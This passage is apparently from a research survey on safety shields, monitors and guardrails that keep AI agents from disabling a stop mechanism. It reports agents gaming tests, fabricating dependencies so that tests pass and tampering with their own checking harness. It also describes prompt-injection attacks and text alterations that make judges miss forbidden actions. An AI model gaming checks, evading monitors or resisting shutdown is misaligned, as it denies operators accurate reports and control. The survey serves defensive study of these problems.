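This is the version for a fixed action, where k is the number of possible next states. On the ramp, k = 2. For the 15-step limit and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 54 million trips, and the robot would hit the lever on 11 million of them. A direct calculation with the true slide probability reduces the total to nearly 10 million trips, which is still far too many to be practical.

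A shield that works makes the shortage worse. Once it keeps the agent off the ramp, the model gets no new data about the ramp and can't correct its mistakes there. He and colleagues noticed something similar in their experiments. The agent whose shield used the environment's own program never entered an unsafe square, but its world model predicted future images less accurately than that of the agent with the latent shield. They suggest that the lack of unsafe examples may be one reason. A reward-seeking agent can make the problem worse by finding the places where the model is too optimistic.

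### Ensembles, pessimism and simulators

One common remedy is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This helps if the models disagree where data are missing, but they may not. A standard way to make them differ is to train each on a random resample of the data. In the corridor, every resample of the ten clean trips contains only clean trips, so models that estimate the slide probability by counting will all estimate 0. Neural networks that start from different random weights may disagree more, but they can also make the same wrong guess. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a rare event can't happen.

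Pessimism works better when data are missing, because an interval stays wide until enough data arrive. The robust shield keeps the ramp closed after ten clean trips, when a resampled ensemble would have opened it. It also leads to lower reward and, in the aircraft task, somewhat lower safety. For a stop line, these losses are usually worth accepting if the agent has enough useful work to do elsewhere.

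Extending pessimism to continuous movement requires further assumptions. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a statistical model whose margin of error widens away from the data. The shield allows an action only if a trusted backup controller could then, with high probability, return the system to a region known to be safe. The designer must supply the controller and the region, and the environment must respond smoothly, so that a small change in position or action has a limited effect. A pole balanced on a cart responds this way, but a stop line doesn't, because it stays intact until the lever moves. Trips that end a few centimeters short of the lever and leave the line intact could lead the model to predict, with a narrow margin of error, that the next few centimeters are safe too.

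Simulators address the shortage of data, since a simulated robot can cut its line a million times without consequences. The interval shields above relied on one to sample every action in every state, and on the grids, the shield that ran the environment's own program allowed no violations. But a simulator contains only what its designers put in. If they left out the lever, the ramp will look safe no matter how many trips are simulated. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that its shield, which looks ahead in a simulation, stayed robust when the environment differed from the one used in training. The tests used grid worlds, where the differences are much simpler than those between a simulated building and a real one.

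Operators can also collect real data safely if they replace the stop line with a dummy cable and keep a second way to stop the robot. The 299 trips needed for a 1% bound would then take some time and use up a few cables. This works for physical parts that engineers can isolate, but not for the operators' own decisions, because nobody can expect a dummy operator to respond as a real one would.

### Guaranteed safe AI

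In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a program with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The shields in the previous section are small examples, with the abstraction as the world model and the safety automaton as the specification. The program aims to cover much more capable systems and much larger parts of the world.

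The hard part of building such a shield is the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models in its research agenda, ranging from probabilistic models of cause and effect to simplified laws of physics that are certain to cover the real behavior. It describes these simplified laws as "challenging to construct". It adds that guarantees can be limited to some modules of a system. That would suit a stop mechanism, because engineers could plausibly write a trustworthy model of a cable, a receiver and a relay, even if nobody can model the building and the people in it.

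In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods, partly because nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. In the ramp example, a proof that the robot stays off the lever depends on the friction of the floor, which changes when someone spills coffee on it. The argument is strong against a guarantee for society as a whole but weaker against one for a locked steel box around the cable, where the proof can leave a wide margin for everything the engineers didn't measure.

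*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a different objection. It proves that no finite formal verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. A shield that blocks whatever it cannot verify will still let nothing forbidden through, but it will also block some harmless behavior, particularly if the agent's plans are complex. The theorem gives no reason to expect false certificates, though an incorrect world model does.

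### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues keep many hypotheses about the world instead of requiring one correct model. Each hypothesis has a probability before seeing the data (the prior) and an updated probability afterward (the posterior). The shield then calculates how likely harm is under the worst hypothesis that is still plausible.

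The bound works because the true hypothesis's posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. If the prior is w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior never falls below δw, however long the agent runs. It falls below δw only if the probability of the observed data, averaged over all the hypotheses by prior weight, is more than 1/δ times their probability under the true hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. A shield that keeps every hypothesis with a posterior of at least δw therefore probably keeps the true one, in which case the highest risk that any of them predicts is an upper bound on the real risk.

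Consider a case with two hypotheses about the ramp, each with a prior of 0.5: it is dry and the robot never slides, or it is slippery and the robot slides 20% of the time. After ten clean trips, the posterior of the slippery hypothesis is 0.107/1.107, or 9.7%. Averaging the two predictions gives a risk of 1.9%, so a shield with a 5% limit would open the ramp. The Bayesian bound includes any hypothesis with a posterior above δw = 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, so the bound is still 20% and the ramp stays closed. The bound excludes the slippery hypothesis only after 17 clean trips in a row, which would happen 2.3% of the time on a slippery ramp.

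Unlike the interval method, this one doesn't need repeated visits to the same state, because a hypothesis can connect what happens in one place with what happens in another. The shield could learn something about the ramp from data about other wet floors in the building. But the designers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they don't know its prior, w. If they want protection even if the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, they have to keep hypotheses with posteriors as low as one in 20 million (at δ = 5%). Some of those will predict disaster from almost any action, so the shield will allow very few actions. Finding the worst plausible hypothesis is also a hard search problem when there are too many to list.

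In 2025, Bengio and colleagues built on this idea when they proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another agent's action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and the 2024 bound doesn't cover the error in that approximation. The bound also doesn't apply if none of the hypotheses is true. If the ramp is dry in summer and icy in winter, but every hypothesis assumes a constant slide probability, 17 trips without a slide in July are enough for the guardrail to allow the ramp in winter.

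## When only a learned classifier can recognize the forbidden outcome

A shield can correctly predict what an action will do and still let a robot disable its stop line, if it misclassifies the predicted outcome as safe. Suppose an indicator lamp lights when a test current reaches a sensor halfway along the stop line's cable, and a robot is about to back into the cable beyond the sensor. The shield's world model correctly predicts that the wires will be severed and the lamp will stay lit. But the classifier that decides whether the line works has learned to rely on the lamp, so it outputs "intact" and the shield allows the move.

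The classifier serves as the labeling function, which maps a state to the facts the safety rule mentions. It can mislabel a state even when the shield has predicted that state correctly. For example, the intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use protect against wrong transition probabilities but not wrong labels.

### What remains of the guarantee

The shield theorems in the last two sections assume correct labels. If the labels come from a classifier, the theorems still hold, but they describe the labels and not the line. A run in which the robot cuts the line must include either a state labeled "cut" or a cut state labeled "intact", so

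P(line cut) ≤ P(some state labeled "cut") + P(some cut state labeled "intact")

The shield can limit only the first term. The second term depends on which states the agent visits, so tests on other states are weak evidence of its size. A classifier could be right in 99.9% of the states that ordinary runs visit but wrong in every state where the break is beyond the sensor.

The opposite mistake reduces usefulness rather than safety. If the classifier labeled the checkpoint "cut", the algorithm from the section on known environments would remove the junction and then the start, and no shield would exist.

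Some shields allow for labeling errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes one that treats noisy sensor readings as probabilities instead of facts. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, assume that the designer knows how the environment behaves but must estimate from labeled examples how often the sensors misread it. Their shield puts an interval around each error rate and tracks every belief about the true state that fits the observations. With high probability over the training data, each action it allows meets a stated level of safety for a limited number of steps, if the true error rates lie within the intervals. This approach suits a camera that misreads signs at a steady rate better than it suits the lamp, whose error rate depends on where the robot damages the cable.

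### Misses and false alarms

Ray's theorem on enforceable rules assumes that every lookup is correct, but the same paper has results for classifiers that make mistakes. The classifier, called a judge, gives each proposed action a risk score, and the shield blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of forbidden actions that get through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions that the shield blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

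Theorem 2 gives the lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule divides the probability of the available information if the action is forbidden by its probability if the action is permitted, and blocks the action when that ratio is high enough. No combination of judges using the same information can do better. Extra information can improve the trade-off, but not necessarily at the miss rate the operators need.

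Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge whose scores for each type of action are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for permitted actions and 2.5 for forbidden ones, which gives the following trade-off.

| Miss rate | Lowest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

This is a fairly good judge. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random forbidden action above a random permitted one, is 96%. Ray also tested 23 real judges, mostly general-purpose language models, on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals an attacker might plant in the data an agent reads. Their AUCs ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better. These judges saw only the instruction, without the events leading up to it.

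Context matters for shutdown because the same command may be authorized or not, depending on who gave it. Another of Ray's tests used 123 pairs. The two versions in each pair contained the same action and text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted data in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorized version higher in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and scored the two versions equally in the other 108.

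### When attempts are rare

Suppose a judge's miss and false-alarm rates are each 1%, far better than any of those 23. If an agent tries to avoid shutdown once in every 100,000 actions, a million actions will include ten attempts and about 10,000 false alarms. The judge will catch 9.9 attempts on average, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. If misses are independent, there is also about a 10% chance that at least one attempt gets through.

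How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a block. If the agent picks another action, it loses 1% of its permitted actions, which the operators may well accept. If a person has to review each alarm for two minutes, the false ones take 333 hours, and the reviewer may stop paying attention long before reaching a real one.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. With the bell-curve judge, a threshold high enough to achieve that would miss 96% of attempts. Adding a second judge may not help. If each judge has a 1% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the shield blocks whatever either one flags, the combined miss rate will be between 0% and 1%, depending on how often the two miss the same actions. The combined false-alarm rate will be between 1% and 2%.

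### What a conformal certificate guarantees

A designer can choose a threshold without knowing how the scores are distributed by using conformal calibration, a method based on ranks. Ray's version starts with n actions known to be forbidden, which the judge scores. If a run has H actions and the operators accept a probability δ of letting a forbidden action through, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n scores, where

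k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down

The method assumes that a new forbidden action is exchangeable with the collected ones, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that its score falls below the threshold is then at most k/(n + 1), and so at most δ/H. Summing this bound over H actions gives at most δ.

If n is small, k rounds down to 0 and the shield blocks everything. This still satisfies the certificate, which limits only misses. To avoid blocking everything with δ = 5% and a single action, the designer needs at least 19 forbidden examples. A limit of 0.1% over a run of 1,000 actions requires at least 999,999. Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole runs and needs only 999 of them, but new runs must then be exchangeable with the calibration runs from beginning to end.

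In Ray's experiment, each calibration used half of the 35 forbidden instructions, fewer than the 19 needed at δ = 5%, so all 23 judges blocked everything at that setting. At δ = 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of forbidden instructions but blocked 78% of permitted ones. At δ = 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it met the 20% limit. Across all judges and four values of δ, the upper bound was within its limit in 26 of 92 cases, and another 24 cases met the limit only by blocking everything.

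The certificate also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. For shutdown avoidance, exchangeability is the harder condition to meet, because operators would have to collect attempts that resemble those the agent will make later, but most of their examples come from staged tests on other models.

### How blocking changes later proposals

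The frontier in Theorem 2 assumes that the shield's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next. Ray shows that without this assumption, scores from unblocked runs are not enough to predict how well a shield will work.

The proof compares two systems, pictured here as robots A and B, that each propose two actions. The judge gives every action the same score, so the scores don't help distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. Each robot's first action is forbidden half the time, and if the shield allows it, the second is always permitted. The two robots therefore behave identically without blocking. After a block, A proposes a permitted action, but B proposes a forbidden one half the time. A shield that must never allow a forbidden action has to block both robots' first actions. It can then allow A's second action but must block B's, so it wrongly blocks an average of 0.5 actions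 per run for A and 1 for B. The designer cannot determine which average to expect from any analysis of unblocked runs.

A shield can block fewer permitted actions if it keeps a record of what it has already blocked. In a two-step model where a blocked agent tries again, Ray calculated the fewest permitted actions a shield must block to keep the risk at 5%. A shield with full memory blocks 0.55 per run, one that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Full memory helps because a second proposal is much more likely to be forbidden if the first one had a high score.

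Ray then ran a real agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out an instruction planted in its data.

| Judge in the shield | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

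The larger judge was much better at telling authorized instructions from unauthorized ones, but its effect on attacks here was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking most of what the agent did. In one group of 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a shield, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The two judges also used different thresholds, so the differences between them can't be attributed to model size alone.

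Blocking sometimes led to successful attacks that would otherwise have failed. Ray reran 389 of the episodes in matched pairs, with and without the shield. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the shield and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. A designer who only counted the attacks in old logs that the shield would have blocked would have missed the attacks that succeeded only with the shield.

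### When someone can alter what the judge reads

Calibration also fails if someone can change the judge's input without changing the action. If such changes can raise the miss rate per action by up to η, Ray's bound on the risk for the whole run rises from δ to δ + Hη. Calibrating to a stricter target of δ/H − η restores the original limit. With a 5% limit over ten actions, the usual target is 0.5% per action. If η is 0.2%, the target falls to 0.3%, which requires at least 333 forbidden examples instead of 199 and causes more false alarms. If η is 0.5% or more, the target is zero or negative, and the shield has to block everything.

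The measured effects were far larger than that. At a fixed threshold, one small change to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The stricter calibration might still work at some thresholds, but a designer needs a verified upper limit on η to use it, and testing a single alteration can't provide that limit.

Rules that don't depend on a judge, such as the ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, are unaffected. Designers therefore have good reason to base as much of a shutdown rule as possible on facts that simple software can check.

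### Eliciting latent knowledge

Changing the threshold won't fix a classifier that has learned to rely on the lamp. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study the general problem of getting a model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that the sensors don't show. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses camera images and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show. A search then picks the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some plans will look good because they keep the diamond safe, and others because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

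A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after tampering must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, because the footage depends on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply training answers only for situations they can understand.

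Two different reporters fit those answers equally well. A direct translator puts the predictor's own representation of the diamond into words, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage. In the corridor, the direct translator would report whether the line works, and the human simulator would report whether the operators would think it works. As long as the lamp is right in every training example, both give the same answers, so training does not evidently favor the direct translator. If the human labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

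Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that favors the direct translator in every conceivable case, and they reject a method once they find a plausible case where it fails. To make the cases precise, they suppose that the predictor and the human each model the world with a network of linked variables.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| People tamper with the vault themselves and label the results | The reporter learns to simulate a very thorough human observer, who still misses tricks beyond human understanding |
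| AI assistants teach people more about the world | Training may find facts faster than people can learn them, even with help |
| People adopt the best predictive model that a search can find | That model may have no variable for "diamond", so they can't use it to answer the question |
| Penalize complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
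| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training examples |
| Penalize reporters that rely on the predictor's final output | The predictor may establish what people will believe before it establishes what is true |
| Penalize reporters that work with many different predictors | A human simulator can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
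| Penalize answers that are inconsistent across cases | A reporter may learn to look consistent without being honest |

Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever set of training examples could make honesty the fastest strategy, and they call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". The counterexamples also don't show that a simple method would fail in practice, since a single unlikely case is enough to rule a method out. In 2021, Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still lists the problem among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

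Operators can check whether a stop line works, without relying on their own understanding, by sending a stop command and seeing whether the robot stops. If they do this in situations where the lamp is misleading, a reporter that copies their beliefs will give wrong answers, and training will favor one that tracks the line. The reporter might still learn to predict whether the robot will stop in a drill rather than when it matters, but that is much closer to what the operators need than whether the lamp is lit. Operators have no comparable test for whether a report has improperly influenced their decision, so the problem is hardest to avoid there.

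### Detecting tampered measurements

A narrower task is to detect when measurements are misleading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as the manipulation of several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. It introduces four text datasets in which each example has several measurements that should all indicate the same fact. In a trusted set, the measurements are always right. In an untrusted set, they are sometimes all positive even though the fact is false, and the detector has to tell these fake positives from real ones without seeing the correct answers.

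One of Roger and colleagues' methods uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the lamp is lit but a current meter at the far end reads zero, something is wrong. A classifier trained on such partly successful tampering may also recognize tampering that makes all the measurements agree. This method did best on invented stories about an AI system that has to meet a profit target, though it was far from perfect. On programs that pass their tests but contain errors, none of the new methods closed much of the gap between simple baselines and a classifier trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the fake positives rather than training an agent to tamper, so the results may not carry over to an agent that finds its own way to do it.

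The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether a measurement looks good for the normal reason. For example, a diamond normally appears on camera because light reflects off it. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but that explanation no longer applies. A detector could flag the change even if nobody anticipated the trick. However, the method requires a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find one inside a large neural network, and the center had neither when it made the proposal.

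Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler statistical versions. They trained two language models to answer correctly when one group of names was in the question and to use a faulty shortcut for another group. Detectors then learned what the models' internal activity looked like on easy, correct answers and had to flag the shortcut on harder questions. The best detector averaged an AUC of 94% on one model but only 79% on the other, where results outside arithmetic were often close to chance. The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so combining them would probably add little.

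In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, again the center's head, describes a plan to find such explanations automatically. The plan assumes that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano considers the first assumption very likely and the second less than 50% likely. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that withheld knowledge was too easy to extract from earlier test models for them to show much about elicitation methods, and trained a considerably more resistant one.

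Agents already produce misleading measurements in ordinary software work. *CheatBench* (2026) found that current agents often cheat across ten categories of task, although the measured rates depend on the task's framing, the tools available and how the grader behaves. In an experiment in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), an agent had to set up software that relied on a missing component, and the tests passed only because the agent had built a replacement for that component. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but didn't prevent it, and some broke the rule just after quoting it, though the samples were small.

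The damage can last if an agent is allowed to edit the software that runs and checks it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that each new version of such an agent inherits earlier versions' changes, so tampered checks can accumulate. A robot that rewired the indicator lamp on one run would leave it lit on every later run, and any classifier trained on those runs would learn from false labels.

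## Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Language-model agents use software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and place orders. Developers usually call a shield or monitor around such an agent a guardrail. The algorithm that computed the winning region needed a list of states, a list of actions and a formal rule, and a software agent comes with none of these.

The state of a computer network includes every file, account and running program, but the agent sees only the small part that reaches it as text. Its actions are open-ended, because a language model writes commands in tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 100,000, which allows around 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token commands. The rules are usually written in ordinary language, such as "leave alone anything the operators need to stop you", and someone has to turn them into tests that a program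 can run.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and the operators use a small program on one of them to stop the agent. If they ask the agent to free up disk space, it may delete that program along with a hundred other files. Like the trip up the ramp, this is an ordinary task with a bad side effect.

### Hand-written rules

The simplest approach is to write the rules by hand. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for this, in which each rule has a trigger, some checks and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a bank transfer can check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user for approval. A rule can also end the run, carry out a fixed action or make the language model reconsider. Two shutdown rules fit this format easily: "before any action, if a stop order has arrived, end the run" and "before any deletion, if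 the target belongs to the stop program, ask the operators".

Each AgentSpec check is a short piece of code. AgentSpec guarantees the response if the trigger occurs and the checks return true, but it doesn't guarantee that they return true whenever they should. It also doesn't compute a winning region, so the designer has to identify every state from which a violation can't be avoided.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec by giving a coding agent 750 risky instructions, covered by 25 hand-written rules. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs, or 79%. Excluding two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, and the robot's completion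 rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. These are good results, but they show how well AgentSpec handles dangers already listed, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks.

A language model can also write the rules. Given a tenth of the risky coding cases, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of the others. Some rules fitted the examples too closely. For instance, a rule against deleting critical configuration files might cover only the files named in the examples. Another rule, meant to prevent damage from spills, banned all pouring, including watering plants.

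### Formally checked rules

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. A language model reads a safety request in ordinary language and writes two things: a program that decides whether to allow an action, and a set of formal conditions that the program must meet. It asks the user about ambiguities, and the system tests the program on generated cases. A verifier then tries to prove a statement of the form

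{C_pre} p {C_post}

The verifier tries to prove that if the conditions C_pre hold when program p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the language model uses the verifier's error report to revise the program. For the server agent, the proof might show that the program always returns "deny" when the input "belongs to the stop program" is true.

The proof shows only that the program applies the given conditions correctly to the given inputs, and a language model supplies both. At runtime, the model reads the agent's messages and fills in the inputs. If it enters "false" for a file the stop program needs, the verified program will correctly allow the deletion. This is the labeling problem from the previous section. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check whether the formal conditions match the original request.

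VeriGuard's developers tested it on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to take over an agent, for instance by planting instructions in the data it reads. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 49.9% of the time without a defense and never with VeriGuard. A language model that judged each action against the request also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 68.3% of its tasks, compared with 85.1% under VeriGuard. In a separate breakdown with Gemini 2.5 Flash, no attacks succeeded even before the researchers added formal verification. Formal verification may still matter for inputs that no test covered, but these experiments can't show that.

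VeriGuard's results also depended on how it responded to a violation. When it only warned the Gemini agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When it blocked the tool call without an explanation, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 44.6% of its tasks. Blocking the call and explaining why also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks.

### Predictions from recorded runs

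Some dangers build up gradually. A household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on may have broken no rule yet, but the risk grows the longer it stays away. ProbGuard, first called Pro2Guard, tries to detect such situations early. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, start with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. The program then counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. If state i occurred nᵢ times and state j came next nᵢⱼ times, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

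P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 to each count keeps the estimate above zero for transitions that are possible but never occurred in the records. After ten clean trips up the ramp, for example, it would put the risk of a slide at 1/12, or 8.3%. From these probabilities, ProbGuard calculates the chance that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

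The result is a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities but no actions to choose from. It describes what this agent has tended to do in these surroundings, whereas the shields in earlier sections allow for anything the agent might do. A chain built from records of a robot that hadn't yet discovered the ramp would predict little risk of a cut line, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues don't update the chain while the agent is in use.

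They also give a statistical bound on the error in the estimated safety probability. Estimating that probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for each household task. The experiments used 30, so the bound doesn't apply to the monitors they tested. Even with enough runs, the bound wouldn't cover errors caused by a badly chosen set of facts. If none of the facts refers to the stop program, ProbGuard can't predict the loss of that program.

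In household tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and no monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Ending the run whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it also reduced task completion to 10.4%. When a warning was added to the agent's prompt instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks.

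Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned of every violation. At the loosest threshold, it raised no false alarms in safe scenarios, but the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. The strictest threshold gave up to 38.66 seconds' warning but also raised false alarms in every safe scenario.

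### A learned winning region

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, come closest to the winning region of a classical shield. Their method, from control theory, starts with a margin ℓ(s) that measures how far state s is from failure. For a shopping agent with a spending limit, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation z is then

V(z) = max over policies of [min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ)]

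V is the smallest margin the agent would reach if it only tried to avoid failure from now on. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable, so the situations where V is at least zero correspond to the winning region.

Nobody can compute V exactly for an agent that reads and writes text, so Pandya and colleagues train a small language model, called ReGuard, to estimate it. ReGuard scores each proposed action by the smallest margin still achievable afterward. If the score is zero or less, ReGuard substitutes its own action. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these estimates and on the simulator used in training, which must return the true outcome of every action.

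In a driving simulation, ReGuard steered the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that could see the true state. It was less reliable as a monitor, detecting only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy then failed to recover. In a shopping test, it kept seven of eight carts under $50, the same number as GPT-4o without special training.

Training a guardrail to protect a stop program is probably harder than training one to protect a shopping budget. A budget runs down gradually, so the guardrail can learn from the shrinking margin before a failure, whereas a stop program is either working or not. In another experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated driver who listened only to urgent warnings, and it learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capital letters. Such a guardrail, if trained to protect a stop mechanism, could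 end up influencing the operators, so it should control only the agent's tool calls and not write messages to people.

### Learned world models

An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a guardrail for such sequences. It compresses the run so far into a list of numbers and predicts how the proposed action will change them. From this prediction, one small network estimates whether the action is itself hazardous, and another estimates whether the run is heading toward a hazard. In training, the correct output for the second network is 1 at a hazardous step and

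exp(−(d − 1)/ρ)

at d steps before the first one, up to a fixed distance. The constant ρ sets how quickly the target fades. The guardrail blocks an action if the hazard score is high, and pauses the run if the combined evidence from both networks is high.

Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs, whereas Ray's certificate in the previous section used forbidden actions. Their method therefore limits false alarms but not misses, and only on runs that resemble the calibration set. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark used for training and calibration, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe test runs and 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it intervened in 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones.

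It also intervened before the first hazardous step in all the SafetyDrift runs it caught, by an average of 3.6 steps. On another benchmark, covering data leaks and misuse of credentials, it intervened before the first hazardous step in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Each check took about 25 milliseconds. SafePred, a guardrail that has a language model write out its predictions, took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests.

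### A diagnostic study

A guardrail can fail because its predictions are wrong or because they don't lead to safer actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines both possibilities. It compares agents with no predictor, agents that could ask one for advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on its predictions. After a veto, the agent received feedback and proposed a revised action, which the guardrail also checked. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

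They tested four agent models on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks with rules about tools and data, and on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Each table cell lists the results with no predictor, with optional advice and with a veto, in that order. The HarnessAudit scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows the percentage of household runs that succeeded and were confirmed safe.

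| Agent model | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

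On the digital tasks, the veto improved safety for all four models, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less of their work. In the household, it clearly helped only Gemini. Optional advice did little in either environment. Agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital runs and at most 16% of household runs. On the digital tasks, they usually changed their next action afterward, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. The veto also raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per digital task, a factor of 6.3, and roughly tripled it in the household.

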